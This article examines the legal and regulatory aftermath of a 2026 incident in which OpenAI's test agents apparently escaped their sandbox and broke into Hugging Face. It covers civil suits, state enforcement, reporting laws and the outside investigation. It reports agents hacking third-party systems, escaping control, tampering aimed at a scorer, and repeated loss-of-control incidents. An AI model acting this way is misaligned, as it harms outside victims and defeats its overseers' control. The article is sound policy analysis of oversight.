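In June, before the intrusion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. An order about priorities can't change what a prosecutor has to prove, so Cohen and colleagues go too far in concluding that companies may now face legal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. Their firm's advice to document every decision to reduce safeguards is sensible, though such records can also show that staff knew of a danger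 and carried on.

### Civil claims since July

The cases brought so far over the July intrusion are civil, and in most of them the plaintiffs either avoid the question of intent or argue for a lower standard.

| Legal route | What the claimant has to show about OpenAI | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CFAA | It intended the access | Nobody chose Hugging Face as a target |
| California's computer crime law | It knowingly accessed the systems or caused the access | Proving "knowingly" |
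| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care | Showing that the harm was foreseeable |
| Strict liability | Its agents caused the harm | Persuading a court to apply this rule |
| Unfair competition and public nuisance | It misled people or endangered the public | Linking the conduct to a public harm |

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The same law also refers to harm to the plaintiff, but the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin,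 *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

Hugging Face would be a more natural plaintiff, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in July that the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A negligence claim wouldn't require malice and would depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains. OpenAI could cite its sandbox and the fact that nobody knew about the flaw, and Hugging Face could respond by citing the earlier escapes and OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July.

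Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a wider dispute over whether companies should be strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were. A good argument for strict liability is that an operator can watch and stop its agents, while a victim can't. But strict liability could also lead laboratories to test dangerous abilities less, or to look less hard for incidents they would have to pay for. With or without strict liability, a court might divide responsibility, because JFrog's software had the flaws, a Modal customer left an application open, and Hugging Face gave its workers too much access.

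State officials have mainly used consumer law. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August to find out whether the company's safety controls had violated the state's consumer protection laws, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026). The US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean the agency has found a violation.

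California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These are allegations, and some of the incidents may have been minor.

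OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's incidents support his point that the problem is shared, but that point doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own tests.

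The state seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, that would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, and reach a far larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up related profits and asks for an order to change its practices, which would probably affect future tests more than the fines would.

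### What the reporting laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The July intrusion apparently did not qualify. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

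The first reason is more convincing because the Hugging Face intrusion was too small to meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight can count, and that part of the definition does not exempt harm to outsiders during internal tests.

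The exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests. It belongs to a separate category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and so shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. That category requires no injury, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to produce deception. ExploitGym was designed to produce hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion arguably did not apply. A regulator would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a greater catastrophic risk. Deception of OpenAI would be difficult to show because the agents aimed their tampering mostly at an automated scorer they imagined. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes the greater risk easier to show by calling the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

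New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover the July intrusion. The trade publication The Paypers reports that the act will give developers with annual revenue above $500 million 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The version legislators first passed would have covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if that behavior clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, so a similar intrusion next year would probably fall below its threshold too and not trigger the shorter reporting deadline.

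Even a report under SB 53 would have gone to a state office, not to the public or the victim. Companies that suffer a data breach often have to notify the people affected, but KQED found no similar rule that makes an AI lab disclose that its model broke into someone else's system. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, still considers it strong but says more work is needed.

Hosting platforms would benefit most from a new rule requiring operators to notify any organisation whose systems their agents entered, regardless of the damage. The notice could list the accounts, credentials and times involved, so the recipient could search its logs. Operators would have to report some harmless intrusions, but a platform can't judge whether an intrusion was harmless until it knows about it.

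### Who investigates the operator

The operator holds most of the evidence about why agents attacked, so outsiders depend on its cooperation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR, which carried out the outside review with Redwood Research, thanked OpenAI for access to raw reasoning and called the arrangement an "excellent precedent".

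The results support METR's case for early access. The researchers published 44 days after the attack ended, long before any court is likely to examine the evidence. They identified a main motive that they could not have found in Hugging Face's logs. OpenAI also let them extend a planned two-day visit to six days when the first data was inadequate.

Critics object that OpenAI decided what the researchers could ask. The review covered a set list of questions and focused on a single week, although agents had misbehaved before and after it. The researchers could not run the internal research model, so they could not test whether it behaved differently under other conditions. Some critics say the review should not be called independent at all, because OpenAI could redact the report and would decide whether to invite the same researchers back.

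The limits on scope seem more serious than the redactions. Readers can't check the authors' assurance about what OpenAI removed, but the published report is unflattering to the company. The authors could give no assurance about anything outside their remit, such as why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the June alert.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three authors, also thinks invitations are not enough. She told Axios that the industry needs rules "enforced uniformly and fairly" (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). Greenblatt jokingly called the review a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI to read the evidence. More people and time would have reduced that reliance.

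Legal compulsion can obtain more information than an invited review, but it also has limits. California's investigators obtained the count of more than 80 incidents, which the outside review was not tasked with collecting. But the state complains that OpenAI answered its September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes the complaint as an accusation of stonewalling, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

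Lawsuits also give an operator reasons to share less. OpenAI's outside lawyers hired CrowdStrike for the company's own investigation. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers after a breach because this can help keep the investigators' work confidential in court.

Some critics would prefer a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The board sets its own scope and publishes its own findings, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. An equivalent for AI incidents could examine an operator's transcripts and a platform's logs together, which no outside investigator could do in full after July. It would need legal power to demand those records and enough staff and computing power to read them.
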